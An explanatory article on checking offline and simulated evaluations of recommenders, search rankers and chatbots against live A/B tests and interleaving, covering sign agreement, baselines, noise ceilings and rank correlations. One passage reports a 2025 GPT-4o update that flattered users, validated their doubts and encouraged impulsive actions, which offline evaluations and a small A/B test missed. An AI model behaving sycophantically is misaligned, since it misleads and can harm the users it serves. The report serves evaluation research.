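# How much deployment evidence is needed before trusting simulated evaluations

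## Offline evaluations, simulators and evidence from deployment

An offline evaluation scores a version of a software system without exposing live users to it. Companies that run search engines, web shops, chatbots and recommender systems (software that chooses which films, songs or products a person sees first) use these evaluations to decide which new versions to try on real people. Some offline evaluations use only logged behaviour. A simulated evaluation also generates what users or the system would have done. For example, a language model might act as a shopper, or a new chatbot might respond in conversations that people had with the old one. Both kinds of evaluation produce predictions about what will happen after release, and these can be wrong. A team can measure the error only by releasing the new version and comparing the results with the prediction. How often a team must do this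 before it can reasonably rely on the simulation is an open question.

### Why live tests are rationed

The standard live trial is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions, usually the current one and a new one, and compares an outcome such as the share of visitors who buy something. The difference in that outcome is the effect. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of likely and unlikely buyers, so a large enough difference can be attributed to the versions.

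How large is large enough? If a company repeated the same test with fresh users, the measured effect would come out a little different each time. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For a yes-or-no outcome with rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, and $n$ users in each group, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

Suppose 4% of visitors buy and each group has 100,000 people. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then about 0.088 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the measured effect. A measured increase in purchases from 4.00% to 4.08% would be too small to distinguish from no effect. With a million people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.028 points, and the same increase is nearly three standard errors above zero.

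Experiments run short of traffic because their precision grows only with the square root of the number of users. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. At Bing, Google and LinkedIn, a single test commonly reaches over a million people. Small effects matter at that scale, because failing to notice a true 0.5% drop in revenue would cost such a company tens of millions of dollars.

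An A/B test usually has to run for more days to include more users. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, explain why tests at the lodging site Airbnb take weeks. Its users travel about twice a year, they may search for several days before booking, and each further improvement to a mature product tends to be small. Even a site with more than enough traffic should run a test for at least a week if the effect varies by day of the week, according to Schultzberg and Ottens (2024), in *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*. For some metrics, however, the variance levels off after perhaps two weeks and running the test longer stops helping, according to *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015).

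Live tests also burden users, because people in the challenger group usually get nothing better and sometimes get something worse. About two-thirds of the promising ideas that Kohavi and colleagues saw tested failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve, and in search engines the failure rate was 80–90%. A live test can also miss harms that its chosen outcome doesn't measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had a small A/B test, because the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

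Some companies ration live experiments less than others. By 2020, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running more than 20,000 a year, partly by placing every user in many tests at once, and Kohavi and colleagues describe the marginal cost of an experiment as approaching zero. Offline evaluation is most useful where purchases are rare, traffic is low, or one bad answer can hurt somebody.

### Interleaving, a cheaper live test

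Interleaving is a faster kind of live experiment for systems that rank things. It merges two rankings into one list, shows that list to one user, and credits whichever ranking supplied the item the user chooses.

The version that Zhang and colleagues built for Airbnb works like picking teams. Suppose the current ranking is a, b, c, d, e, the challenger's is b, c, a, f, g, and a coin flip lets the current ranking go first. The first round takes a from the current ranking and b from the challenger, and because they differ, they enter the merged list as a competing pair. Next, c is the highest unused item in both rankings, so it enters without credit to either. Then d competes with f, and the user sees a, b, c, d, f. A booking of f counts for the challenger, and a booking of c counts for neither. Because the coin decides which ranking goes first, neither gets the better position more often.

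Each user sees results from both rankings at the same time, so differences between people, a large source of noise in an A/B test, mostly cancel out. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) gives another reason why interleaving is efficient. Users leave once they find something satisfactory, so the better ranking takes clicks that the worse one would have received if shown alone.

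At Airbnb, interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. In 29 cases with both results, the two methods agreed on direction 82% of the time, and the correlation between their measured effects was 0.6. In one kind of disagreement, a challenger moved some listings up to serve a second objective while aiming to leave bookings unchanged. Bookings did stay level in the A/B test, but the challenger lost badly in interleaving because the merged list placed its listings beside others with a higher chance of a booking. Companies don't release the merged list, so a preference within it is only a proxy for the effect of a release. Interleaving also exposes live users, so it can't replace an offline evaluation when exposure is the problem.

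### The offline substitutes

An offline check at Airbnb takes one or two hours. The traditional method scores a ranking against logged data. The evaluator hides the later part of each user's history, has the new system produce a list from the earlier part, and checks where the hidden items rank. Recall at 20 is the share of hidden items that appear in the top 20. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first hidden item in the list, so it is 1/3 if that item is third. Another common metric, NDCG, gives credit for every hidden item in the list, but less for those further down.

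These metrics reward a system for predicting users' behaviour, but a system that did this perfectly would recommend what users were going to find on their own, as Hidasi and Czapp (2023) explain in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*. The log also holds no clicks on items that the old system never showed. Schultzberg and Ottens observe that the more a new version differs from the old one, the less of its output can be evaluated from the log. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, report that a "weak or missing correlation" between offline and online comparisons is a common finding and an unsolved research problem.

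Other methods are designed to approximate the live outcome more closely. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, reweight the logs so that choices the new system would make more often count for more. Simulated users remove the dependence on logged clicks. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, give a language model a persona (such as a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics), describe a banner on a shopping page, and ask whether this person would click. Comparing the answers for many personas under the old and new banners gives a simulated effect. For chatbots, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations and have an unreleased model write the next reply, to estimate how often the model will misbehave.

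In practice, teams use inexpensive estimates from these methods to narrow the pool of candidates, then test the few that remain in a live experiment. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), which uses a language model to judge between lists of recommendations, aims to improve the early screening and keeps the final live test. Whether a simulation can replace more of the live testing depends on how well its past predictions have matched live results.

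### How to check a prediction

A team fixes its simulator and measuring procedure, writes down a prediction, deploys the new version, measures the outcome on live users in the same way, and compares it with the prediction. The team then repeats the process for each later version.

Each step is easy to get slightly wrong. Williams and colleagues froze the instructions for the language model that labels misbehaviour and reran the same labelling on real traffic after release, so that a change in labelling could not be mistaken for a change in the model. They also fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before inspecting the held-out production measurements. But those predictions included a pipeline update made after GPT-5.4's release, which is a weaker safeguard than fixing the predictions before release. At Airbnb, engineers often adjust a ranker between the early check and the A/B test. Zhang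 and colleagues therefore kept only the cases with minor adjustments or none, since otherwise the prediction and the result would concern different versions.

Many checks of simulators are retrospective. In *Squoosh Bench*, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) took 318 finished website tests, hid the results from the simulator, and scored its predictions. The authors work for Squoosh AI, which developed the simulator, and they do not know how far the tested sites overlap with its training data. A retrospective study is much faster than waiting for new releases, but information about past results may leak into the simulator's predictions. They advise teams considering such a tool to record forecasts before sending live traffic.

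Every completed check, forwards or backwards, yields one deployed comparison, which is a live result for two versions that can be used to test the offline prediction for the same two. Evidence about whether a simulator predicts live results is counted in these comparisons, however many simulated shoppers or sessions are run for each. Hut and Masoero ran 1,000 simulated shoppers on each of 67 past comparisons, which gives 67 units of evidence. Pasula and colleagues ran 2,000 shopping sessions for each of their 318 comparisons, which gives 318 units, although the sessions total 636,000.

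A decomposition from Hut and Masoero shows why. Write $\hat{s}$ for the effect in the simulation as run, $s$ for the effect the same simulator would give if it covered every user in the experiment, and $\tau$ for the true effect on real people. Then

$$\hat{s} - \tau = (s - \tau) + (\hat{s} - s)$$

Adding simulated shoppers shrinks the second bracket but not the first. If the language model responds too strongly to discount banners, so will a million simulated shoppers, and their average will be precise but wrong. Only live results provide information about $s - \tau$. Even deployed comparisons can provide less evidence than their number suggests. The 318 website tests came from more than 40 sites, so many sites supplied several tests. Tests on one site can share audiences and design features, so the simulator's errors on them may be correlated.

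### What a good record would license

A run of successful comparisons supports trust in some particular use of the simulator. From the weakest claim to the strongest, a team might want to say that the simulation can do the following:

1. weed out bad candidates;
2. pick the better of two versions;
3. put many versions in order;
4. predict the size of an effect, meaning how much better or worse a version will do;
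5. predict an absolute rate, such as the number of replies in every 100,000 that will contain a certain kind of misbehaviour.

Schultzberg and Ottens would mostly limit offline evaluations to weeding out bad versions. They treat offline checks as necessary criteria. For example, a search engine for music and podcasts that returns only music has failed, whatever else it does well, but passing the check doesn't mean that anybody will like it. Even this use of offline evaluations needs a track record, since it can discard good versions. In the study by Pasula and colleagues, the simulator had not favoured 19 of the 137 variants that won their live tests.

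Williams and colleagues call accurate rates the most ambitious measure of success. In their results, replayed conversations gave the right direction of change 84% of the time when the real frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but the predicted rates could be far off. For one behaviour in GPT-5.4, the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

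To illustrate the separation, suppose a shop has a current version, A, and four candidates. The live column gives the true share of visitors who buy, which two simulators have each predicted.

| System | Live rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 4.00% | 9.0% | 4.02% |
| B | 4.08% | 11.0% | 3.98% |
| C | 4.04% | 10.0% | 4.05% |
| D | 3.96% | 8.0% | 4.06% |
| E | 3.40% | 3.0% | 3.45% |

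Simulator X ranks the systems in the correct order, so it picks the better version in every pairwise comparison. However, it predicts that B will add 2 percentage points to the purchase rate, 25 times the true gain of 0.08, and its predicted purchase rates are more than double the real ones for every system except E. A team could safely use X to choose what to ship, but not to forecast revenue.

Simulator Y ranks D first, although D does worse than the version already in place, and it ranks B, which is actually the best, below A. Yet its predictions are never off by more than 0.1 points, so they would look excellent on a chart of predicted against actual rates. Both simulators would correctly rule out E.

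Perfect predictions of every rate would also give every effect, and therefore the order. When predictions contain errors, fairly accurate rates can still give the wrong effects or order, because an error of 0.1 points is small relative to a rate of 4% but large relative to a gap of 0.04. A team therefore has to test the specific claim it intends to use, even if the predictions have already passed a test of a nominally stronger one.

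The live figures in the table are invented, so they have no sampling error. Even with a million users on each version, a real A/B test would measure the difference between two versions with a standard error of about 0.028 points. It could not reliably tell C from A, so its result would be weak evidence for or against either simulator on that pair.

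## Sign agreement: does the simulation pick the better version?

Sign agreement is the share of deployed comparisons in which the offline evaluation picked the version that did better live. If the offline and live results point the same way in $C$ comparisons out of $N$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{C}{N}$$

Sign agreement ignores the size of the differences between versions. In the shop example, simulator Y's rates are accurate, but it puts only five of the ten pairs of versions in the right order. Its sign agreement is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing would achieve on average. Four of the five correct pairs involve version E, which is so much worse than the rest that almost any simulator would rank it last.

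A score of 70% can therefore mean very different things. If the new version won 75% of the live tests, always picking the new version would beat the simulator. If the live tests were so noisy that their results showed the wrong winner 30% of the time, even picking the true winner every time would score only about 70%. Interpreting the score requires an uninformed baseline, which is the score of a rule that uses no information about the test, and a noise ceiling, which is the highest agreement possible given the uncertainty in the live results.

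### Uninformed baselines

A coin scores 50%, but a constant guess usually does better. If the new version won a share $b$ of the live tests, the rule "the new version always wins" scores $b$. More generally, a forecaster who picks the new version in a share $r$ of tests, with no idea which ones deserve it, can expect to agree with the live result in a share

$$rb + (1-r)(1-b)$$

With $b = 0.76$ and $r = 0.8$, that is 66%, all of it from a general preference for new versions.

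The 76% comes from a real case library, which Dooskin (2026) used in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*. The library belongs to an agency that redesigns websites to increase sales, and the new page had won 257 of its 337 decided tests. Teams build pages they expect to win, and curators like to show off wins, so Dooskin estimates that always picking the new page would score 75–85% on such catalogues.

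Dooskin had a language model look at screenshots of the old and new pages and vote repeatedly on which had won. The votes were unanimous on 33 of the held-out tests, and the model picked the winner in 25 of them (75.8%). The new page had won 31 of the 33, so always picking the new page would have scored 93.9%. The model was wrong all six times it chose the old page, and it missed both tests that the old page had won.

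Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with $e$, the agreement expected from a forecaster with the same preferences and no knowledge:

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha - e}{1 - e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the model picked the new page in 27 of 33 tests, so $e = \frac{27}{33}\cdot\frac{31}{33} + \frac{6}{33}\cdot\frac{2}{33} \approx 0.78$, and kappa is about −0.10. On the main set of 330 tests, kappa was 0.14, slightly above chance.

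The same company, Squoosh, later reported a much stronger result for its shopping simulator. On the 250 tests with a clear live winner, Pasula and colleagues found sign agreement of 84.8%, against 54.8% for always picking the new page. When the simulator also had to predict which tests would be inconclusive, it was right on 84.0% of all 318 tests, against 43.1% for the best rule that always predicts the same outcome. That works out to a kappa of about 0.75. Three general-purpose models given the same pages scored between 51% and 62%.

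A general preference for new pages could not produce such a margin, but leaked results could. The study also gives no noise ceiling, so it is hard to judge how plausible it is that the simulator identified 55 of the 68 inconclusive tests. Whether a test ends inconclusively is partly luck, since a true effect right at the threshold of significance would reach it in only about half of reruns.

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 935 shoppers on 40 marketing tests, after dropping ambiguous ones. Sign agreement was 75% on the 20 tests that measured clicks and 80% on the 20 that measured subscriptions. Asking the same language model once to forecast each test, without simulating shoppers, gave 45% and 65%. The simulated shoppers therefore got six more click tests and three more subscription tests right, which is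 encouraging but rests on very few tests.

### Sixty-seven marketing tests at Amazon

In an August 2026 study, Hut and Masoero compared their results with both kinds of reference point. They used 67 past comparisons from Amazon, which tested how different text, images and layouts in marketing material affected the share of people who clicked. Most of the live effects were small. The simulator was a general-purpose language model with no special tuning.

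Each comparison used 1,000 simulated shoppers, each representing a real customer from the live test. Every simulated shopper saw both versions in random order, which can't happen in an ordinary A/B test. As in interleaving, this cancels out differences between people. Showing each simulated shopper both versions, instead of splitting them into two groups, cut the standard error by a factor of about 2.4 and raised sign agreement from 65% to 70%.

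| Measure | Simulator | Uninformed rules | Rerun of the live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.70 | 0.50 (coin), 0.57 (always positive) | 0.69 |
| Sign overlap | 0.70 | 0.66 (random probability), 0.75 (always 0.5) | not given |
| Launch alignment | 0.41 | 0.33 (random decision) | not given |

With a sign agreement of 0.70, the simulator was right on 47 tests. Predicting a positive effect every time would have been right on 38. The two methods agree whenever the simulator predicts a positive effect, so its nine-test lead comes entirely from tests where it predicted that the new version would lose. For example, getting 12 of 15 such predictions right, or 19 of 29, would produce this lead. Hut and Masoero don't give this breakdown, but they report that the simulator predicted positive effects too often. The lead is roughly two standard errors, which suggests some skill but doesn't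 establish it.

Sign overlap takes confidence into account. For each test, the live data give a probability $h$ that the new version is better, and the simulation gives a probability $q$. The test's score is $1 - |h - q|$, and sign overlap is the average score over all tests. If $h$ is 60%, a forecast of 50% scores 0.90, while a forecast of 99% scores only 0.61, even though it picks the more likely winner.

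On uncertain tests, a forecaster can score well by always answering 0.5. Doing so would have scored 0.75 on the Amazon tests, while the simulator scored 0.70. The simulator's forecasts were far more confident than the live data warranted because its simulated effects were much too large.

Launch alignment turns the same probabilities into decisions. A new version counts as harmful below 0.33, ready to launch above 0.66, and inconclusive in between. The simulator reached the same decision as the live data in 41% of tests, compared with 33% expected from choosing at random. This 8-point improvement is weak, given a standard error of 6 points. Overconfidence also lowered agreement by pushing forecasts out of the inconclusive range.

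Hut and Masoero conclude that the directional results are not clear evidence of signal. That seems right, because the two measures that account for confidence do not confirm the lead in sign agreement.

Hut and Masoero had more success with the size of the effects. The uncorrected forecasts were off by several times the median live effect. To correct the forecasts, they had the simulator predict how customers behaved under the old version before each test began, fitted a curve from those predictions to what the customers had actually done, and then applied the curve to the simulated test. On 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, after subtracting the noise in the live results, so the typical error was about nine times smaller.

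It would also help to compare the corrected forecasts with a baseline that predicts "no effect" for every test, which the study doesn't do. That baseline would probably have done much better than the uncorrected simulator because the true effects were small. Shrinking exaggerated effects also does little to show which version is better, since a forecast of +10% that becomes +1% still has the same sign.

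### How high could a perfect forecaster score?

The 0.69 in the table is the chance that two independent runs of the same live test would agree in sign. Hut and Masoero call it an upper bound for any forecast that is no more informative than a rerun. A better-informed forecast can exceed it, so a simulator at 0.70 could still improve.

Suppose that a live test shows the true sign with probability $p$. Two runs agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rerun rate is

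$$R = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting $R = 0.69$ and solving gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2R - 1}}{2} \approx 0.81$$

A perfect forecaster always predicts the true sign, so it agrees with a live result whenever that result has the right sign, which is 81% of the time. A rerun agrees less often because it is also noisy.

This assumes that all the tests are equally noisy. At the opposite extreme, 38% of the tests could have effects so clear that every run gets them right, while the other 62% are coin flips. Reruns would then agree in $0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69$ of cases. A perfect forecaster would do no better, because it could only guess the results of the other 62%.

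Every other mixture falls between these two. If $x = 2p - 1$ for each test, $x$ runs from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for certainty. The rerun rate of 0.69 equals $(1 + \overline{x^2})/2$, so the average of $x^2$ is 0.38. The perfect forecaster's score is $(1 + \bar{x})/2$, and the average of $x$ can be from 0.38 to $\sqrt{0.38} \approx 0.62$. The ceiling is therefore between 69% and 81%. The live tests split about evenly into launches, harmful versions and inconclusive results, so they probably lie well inside both extremes. The ends of the range are approximate because the rerun rate is an estimate.

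Neuroscientists testing models that predict brain recordings often make the same mistake. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, note that researchers often take the correlation between repeated recordings to be the highest correlation a model could reach. When the signal is the same each time and only the noise varies, the real ceiling is the square root of that correlation. Sign agreement follows the same rule once it is rescaled to $2\alpha - 1$, which gives a coin flip a score of 0. With equally noisy tests, the rerun scores 0.38 and the perfect forecaster scores 0.62. Maier and colleagues also found that the usual methods of estimating ceilings from repeated recordings can underestimate them.

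An imperfect forecaster can still match a test's result more often than a rerun of the test would. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two people who sorted items into two classes, each with some randomness. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.16. A simple statistical model trained on 1,000 of their noisy labels agreed with them at about 0.35, because it had averaged out much of the randomness. It would also agree with one person's labels better than that person would when labelling everything a second time. However, a model that lacked information the people relied on could agree with them less than they agreed with each other, and simulated shoppers may well lack such information.

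Noise in the live tests also pulls every agreement score towards 50%. If a simulator picks the truly better version with probability $s$, and its mistakes are independent of the noise in the live test, the expected agreement is $sp + (1-s)(1-p)$. With $p = 0.81$, an observed agreement of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 82%, and the 57% for "always positive" corresponds to about 61%. This correction also raises the standard error from 6 points to about 10. The Amazon simulator might therefore be considerably better than its observed agreement suggests, but the tests are too noisy to tell.

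That calculation fails if the forecasts and the recorded results share mistakes. Dooskin found that 44% of the recorded winners in the agency's library came from tests without a statistically significant difference. Noise in those labels should have lowered the model's kappa, but kappa was slightly higher on all the tests (0.14) than on the significant ones alone (0.11). Dooskin suspects that the curators' choices and the language model's forecasts reflect the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page. The difference in kappa is too small to prove that, but the suspicion is reasonable wherever people had some freedom in naming a winner.

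### How an offline metric reached 94%

Much higher agreement is possible under better conditions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of ranking models for Amazon's product search. The study used logged data rather than simulated users and predates the language-model simulators described above. They determined the better model in each pair through live interleaving, measured by the number of products bought. Offline, they replayed about two million real queries soon after shoppers made them and scored the resulting rankings with 36 metrics.

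The metrics differed mainly in how they measured which products should rank highly. Some used actual purchases in response to the query. Others used an estimated purchase probability, which is purchases divided by the number of times shoppers saw the product, corrected for its position on the page.

| Offline metrics | All 114 pairs | 101 pairs with a significant live difference |
|---|---|---|
| Using actual purchases | 89–94% | 94–97% |
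| Using purchase probability | 62–75% | 66–78% |

The best metrics picked the live winner in 107 of the 114 pairs. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a rule that always gives the same answer would have been right, so we can't tell how much the metrics improve on that baseline.

The live results were unusually clear, which raised the ceiling. If the error in a live test follows a normal distribution, the chance that the test shows the true sign depends only on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error:

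| True effect, in standard errors | Live test shows the true sign | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The middle column is also the score a perfect forecaster would get. In the shop example, a test with 100,000 people in each group would show the wrong version ahead about 18% of the time, because B's true lead over A is slightly less than one standard error at that size. With a million people in each group, that would almost never happen.

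Interleaving gets a similar gain in precision without the extra people. Bi, Castells and colleagues, in *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, describe it as orders of magnitude more sensitive than an A/B test. Zhang and colleagues measured a fiftyfold saving in traffic at Airbnb. With the same traffic as an A/B test, that would make an effect about seven times larger relative to its standard error, since $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. An effect of half a standard error in an A/B test would be about 3.5 standard errors in interleaving, and the ceiling on sign agreement would rise from 69% to nearly 100%.

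The Amazon search results fit this explanation. The best metrics were right on 98 of the 101 significant pairs, so they must have been right on nine of the other 13, or 69%. Thirteen pairs is a very small sample, but we would expect a drop when the live winner is in doubt. Excluding such pairs raises the score without improving the metric.

Benomar and colleagues used simulated people to rate 100 books, 100 jokes and 100 films, then checked whether the simulated ratings put each pair within a set in the same order as real users' average ratings. The simulation picked the better item more often when the real gap between the two was wider.

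A clear live result makes high agreement possible, but the offline metric still has to measure the right thing. On the same pairs and queries, NDCG reached 94% agreement when computed from actual purchases but at most 75% when computed from purchase probabilities, so the formula alone doesn't explain the high agreement. Actual purchases are probably the better label because they are closer to what the live measure counts. At Airbnb, Zhang and colleagues say that NDCG and the booking rate often disagree.

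Greater offline precision would not have made the weaker metrics reliable. Wang and colleagues also checked how often each metric found a statistically significant difference between two of their ranking models, over all 6,328 possible pairs. NDCG with purchase probabilities did so for just over 99% of pairs, slightly more often than NDCG with actual purchases, but its results were also more often wrong about which model was better.

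High agreement is informative even when nobody knows exactly how noisy the live tests were. *Model-free Sign Estimation for High-Throughput Screenings* (2022) proves that if a live test is right at least half the time, the share of wrong forecasts is at most twice the expected rate of disagreement. This is because a wrong forecast will then disagree with the live test at least half the time. The best metrics for Amazon search disagreed with 6% of the live results so, ignoring sampling error, they were wrong about at most 12% of the pairs. For the simulator that disagreed with 30% of the marketing tests, the bound is 60%, which is too loose to be informative.

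However, the 94% is agreement with interleaving, which is only a proxy for the A/B test. At Airbnb, interleaving and A/B tests agreed on direction 82% of the time. If the same held at Amazon, a metric that matched interleaving in 94% of cases would match the A/B test in 76% to 88%, depending on how many of its disagreements with interleaving fell on pairs where interleaving also disagreed with the A/B test. Noise in the A/B tests would account for part of the drop from 94%.

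## Rank correlation across systems

Teams often have more than two versions to choose from, such as five settings of a recommender or nine chatbots. A rank correlation measures how closely the offline order of these versions matches their live order. It ranges from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they match exactly.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Among $n$ systems there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If the two orders agree on $P$ of them and disagree on $Q$, then

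$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

When there are no ties, tau is the sign agreement over all pairs, rescaled to $2\alpha - 1$.

Spearman's rho depends on how far each system moves between the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks, and again there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the shop example, simulator Y put the five versions in this order:

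| System | Live rank | Simulator Y's rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the ten pairs are in the right order, so tau is 0. The squared rank differences add up to 18, so rho is $1 - 108/120 = 0.10$. Rho is usually larger in magnitude than tau, so a rho from one study and a tau from another are not comparable.

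Pearson's correlation, the ordinary kind, uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. For the same predictions it is 0.97, because E sells far less than the others both live and in the simulation. Without E, it falls to −0.75. One very bad system can make a Pearson correlation high even if the simulator can't order the versions a team would seriously consider.

### When only the best version ships

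Suppose two simulators each rank five versions of a system, and one swaps only the best two while the other swaps only the worst two. Both rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.8 and a Spearman's rho of 0.9 against the true order. But a team that ships the top-ranked version would end up with the second-best one if it relied on the first simulator.

Top-weighted correlations penalise mistakes near the top more heavily. One of them, AP correlation, goes down the offline order from second place. For the system in place $i$, let $c_i$ be the number of systems above it that also beat it live. Then

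$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{c_i}{i-1} - 1$$

A mistake in second place removes a whole term from the sum, because only one system is ranked above it, while the same mistake in fifth place takes away a quarter of a term. The simulator that swaps the best two versions therefore scores 0.50, and the one that swaps the worst two scores 0.875. Simulator Y scores −0.25, lower than its tau of 0, because it ranks D first.

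A simpler check is how often the offline winner also wins live. This ignores the size of the loss from a wrong choice. A team can measure that loss as regret, the live gap between the best version and the one the simulator picked. The shop's regret would be 0.04 percentage points if it chose C instead of B, and 0.12 if it followed simulator Y and chose D.

### Near-ties

Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between systems, so a simulator can score lower for failing to reproduce noise in the live results. In *Random Performance Differences Between Online Recommender System Algorithms*, Gebremeskel and de Vries (2016) compared five news recommenders on live websites over 86 days. Two of the five were copies of the same algorithm, yet they ranked second and fourth, with click-through rates of 0.85% and 0.78%.

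The standard error of the difference between the copies is about 0.05 points, so a gap of 0.07 points is unremarkable. The leader, at 0.86%, was clearly better only than the recommender in last place, at 0.71%. If the top four were equally good, the observed order of six of the ten pairs would be random, and even an evaluator who knew the truth would have to guess those six and would average a tau of only 0.4. Someone who checked the results every day would also have found a "significant" difference between the two copies on two of the days.

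The shop has the same problem. With 100,000 visitors per version, even a simulator that ranked the versions correctly would average a tau of about 0.7 against the live results. Top-weighted correlations can make this worse, since the leading candidates are often the hardest to separate. Regret is less affected, because confusing two nearly equal versions barely increases it. A team can also leave out the pairs that the live test could not resolve, as long as it reports how many it dropped.

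### Offline and live orders of recommenders, 2013–2023

Several older studies compared offline rankings of recommenders with live ones. The offline scores came from logged data, not simulated users, and in most of the results the two rankings agreed poorly.

*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014) compared three strategies on a Swiss news site: recommending the most popular stories, recommending random stories, and using a context tree that adapted to the sequence of articles a visitor was reading. The offline test checked whether a reader's next click was among the three stories recommended. Recommending popular stories scored highest offline but had the lowest click-through rate live, below random stories. Only one of the three pairs of strategies kept its order, so tau is −0.33.

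The offline log came from a period when the site had no recommender. Readers clicked on popular stories because the front page displayed them, so a strategy could score well offline by predicting those clicks. Once live, the strategy recommended stories that people had already seen. More generally, Castells and Jannach explain that offline metrics reward popularity because the items with the most clicks in a recommender's training data also tend to have the most clicks in its test data.

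In 2013, Beel, Langer and colleagues found more mixed results for research-paper recommendations in *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations*. They studied Docear, a program in which researchers organise their reading as mind maps. Docear assembled each recommendation algorithm at random from many settings instead of choosing from a fixed list, so the study compared the options for one setting at a time. Offline, the team hid the last paper each user had downloaded and checked whether it appeared among ten recommendations. Online, they measured the click-through rate on 57,050 recommendations to 1,311 users. The last column of the table gives Spearman's rho, calculated from their figures.

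| Setting | Options | Offline winner | Live winner | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of term weights in matching | 2 | on | on | 1.00 |
| Number of terms describing the user | 11 | 26–100 | 101–250 | 0.75 |
| How to weight the terms | 3 | by the user's own mind maps | by the user's own mind maps | 0.50 |
| Number of recent mind-map entries | 6 | 50–99 | 500–999 | −0.54 |
| Kind of entries | 4 | edited | moved | −0.80 |
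| Terms or citations | 2 | terms | citations | −1.00 |

The option that won offline also won live in two of the six settings. That isn't a reliable success rate, because Beel and colleagues had space to present only some of their results, and a rho over two or three options can take very few values. But some of the reversals were large. Citations scored 0.96% offline and terms scored 5.57%, so a team using the offline test as a filter would probably have dropped citations. In live use, citations had a click-through rate of 8.27% and terms 6.34%.

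Beel and colleagues suspect that the hidden papers were a poor standard for judging recommendations. A researcher's collection contains only papers the researcher already knows, so a recommender gets no credit for finding an equally relevant paper that is new to them. Clicks are also an imperfect standard, since users often judge a paper by its title, but they do seem to track satisfaction. In a dissertation on the same system, Beel found a correlation of 0.78 between click-through rates and user ratings.

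Such reversals might occur because the people in the log differ from the people in the live test. *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* (Stella, Rossetti and Zanker, 2016) removed that difference by using the same participants for both. The offline accuracy ranking still clearly contradicted the ranking from the participants' own feedback, so a change of users can't be the whole explanation. However, the participants had been invited to an experiment, so this is weaker evidence about a deployed product.

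The broadest of these comparisons is by Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*. They ran five models, all variants of one algorithm, on each of five live services: a liquor shop, a pet shop, a fashion shop, a supplier of African goods and a video-streaming site. Over 18 days, they measured the share of live recommendations that led to a click within ten minutes.

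The model with the highest recall, the usual offline metric, was also the best live performer 12.86% of the time. Choosing at random among five models would succeed 20% of the time. Kasalický and colleagues then predicted each click only from the user's earlier clicks and gave less credit for recommending popular items. With the best version of this modified metric, the top-scoring model was the best live performer 34.29% of the time.

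These percentages are based on less evidence than their decimal places imply. The team calculated each metric for 14 lengths of recommendation list on five services, and the two results correspond to 9 and 24 of those 70 cases. But there were only five live winners to predict. The team also used those same five services to choose the best metric from 42 combinations, so the chosen metric may do worse on a sixth. It is plausible to correct for popularity and timing, but five services are too few to show that this particular correction works.

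Adding more metrics of the same kind is unlikely to help. In *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, Maksai, Garcin and Faltings found that seven accuracy measures all had correlations above 0.9 with one another on the swissinfo.ch data. They also tried to predict click-through rates from several kinds of metric at once. Measures of how much the recommendations differed between users, and of how unexpected but useful they were, proved about as important as accuracy.

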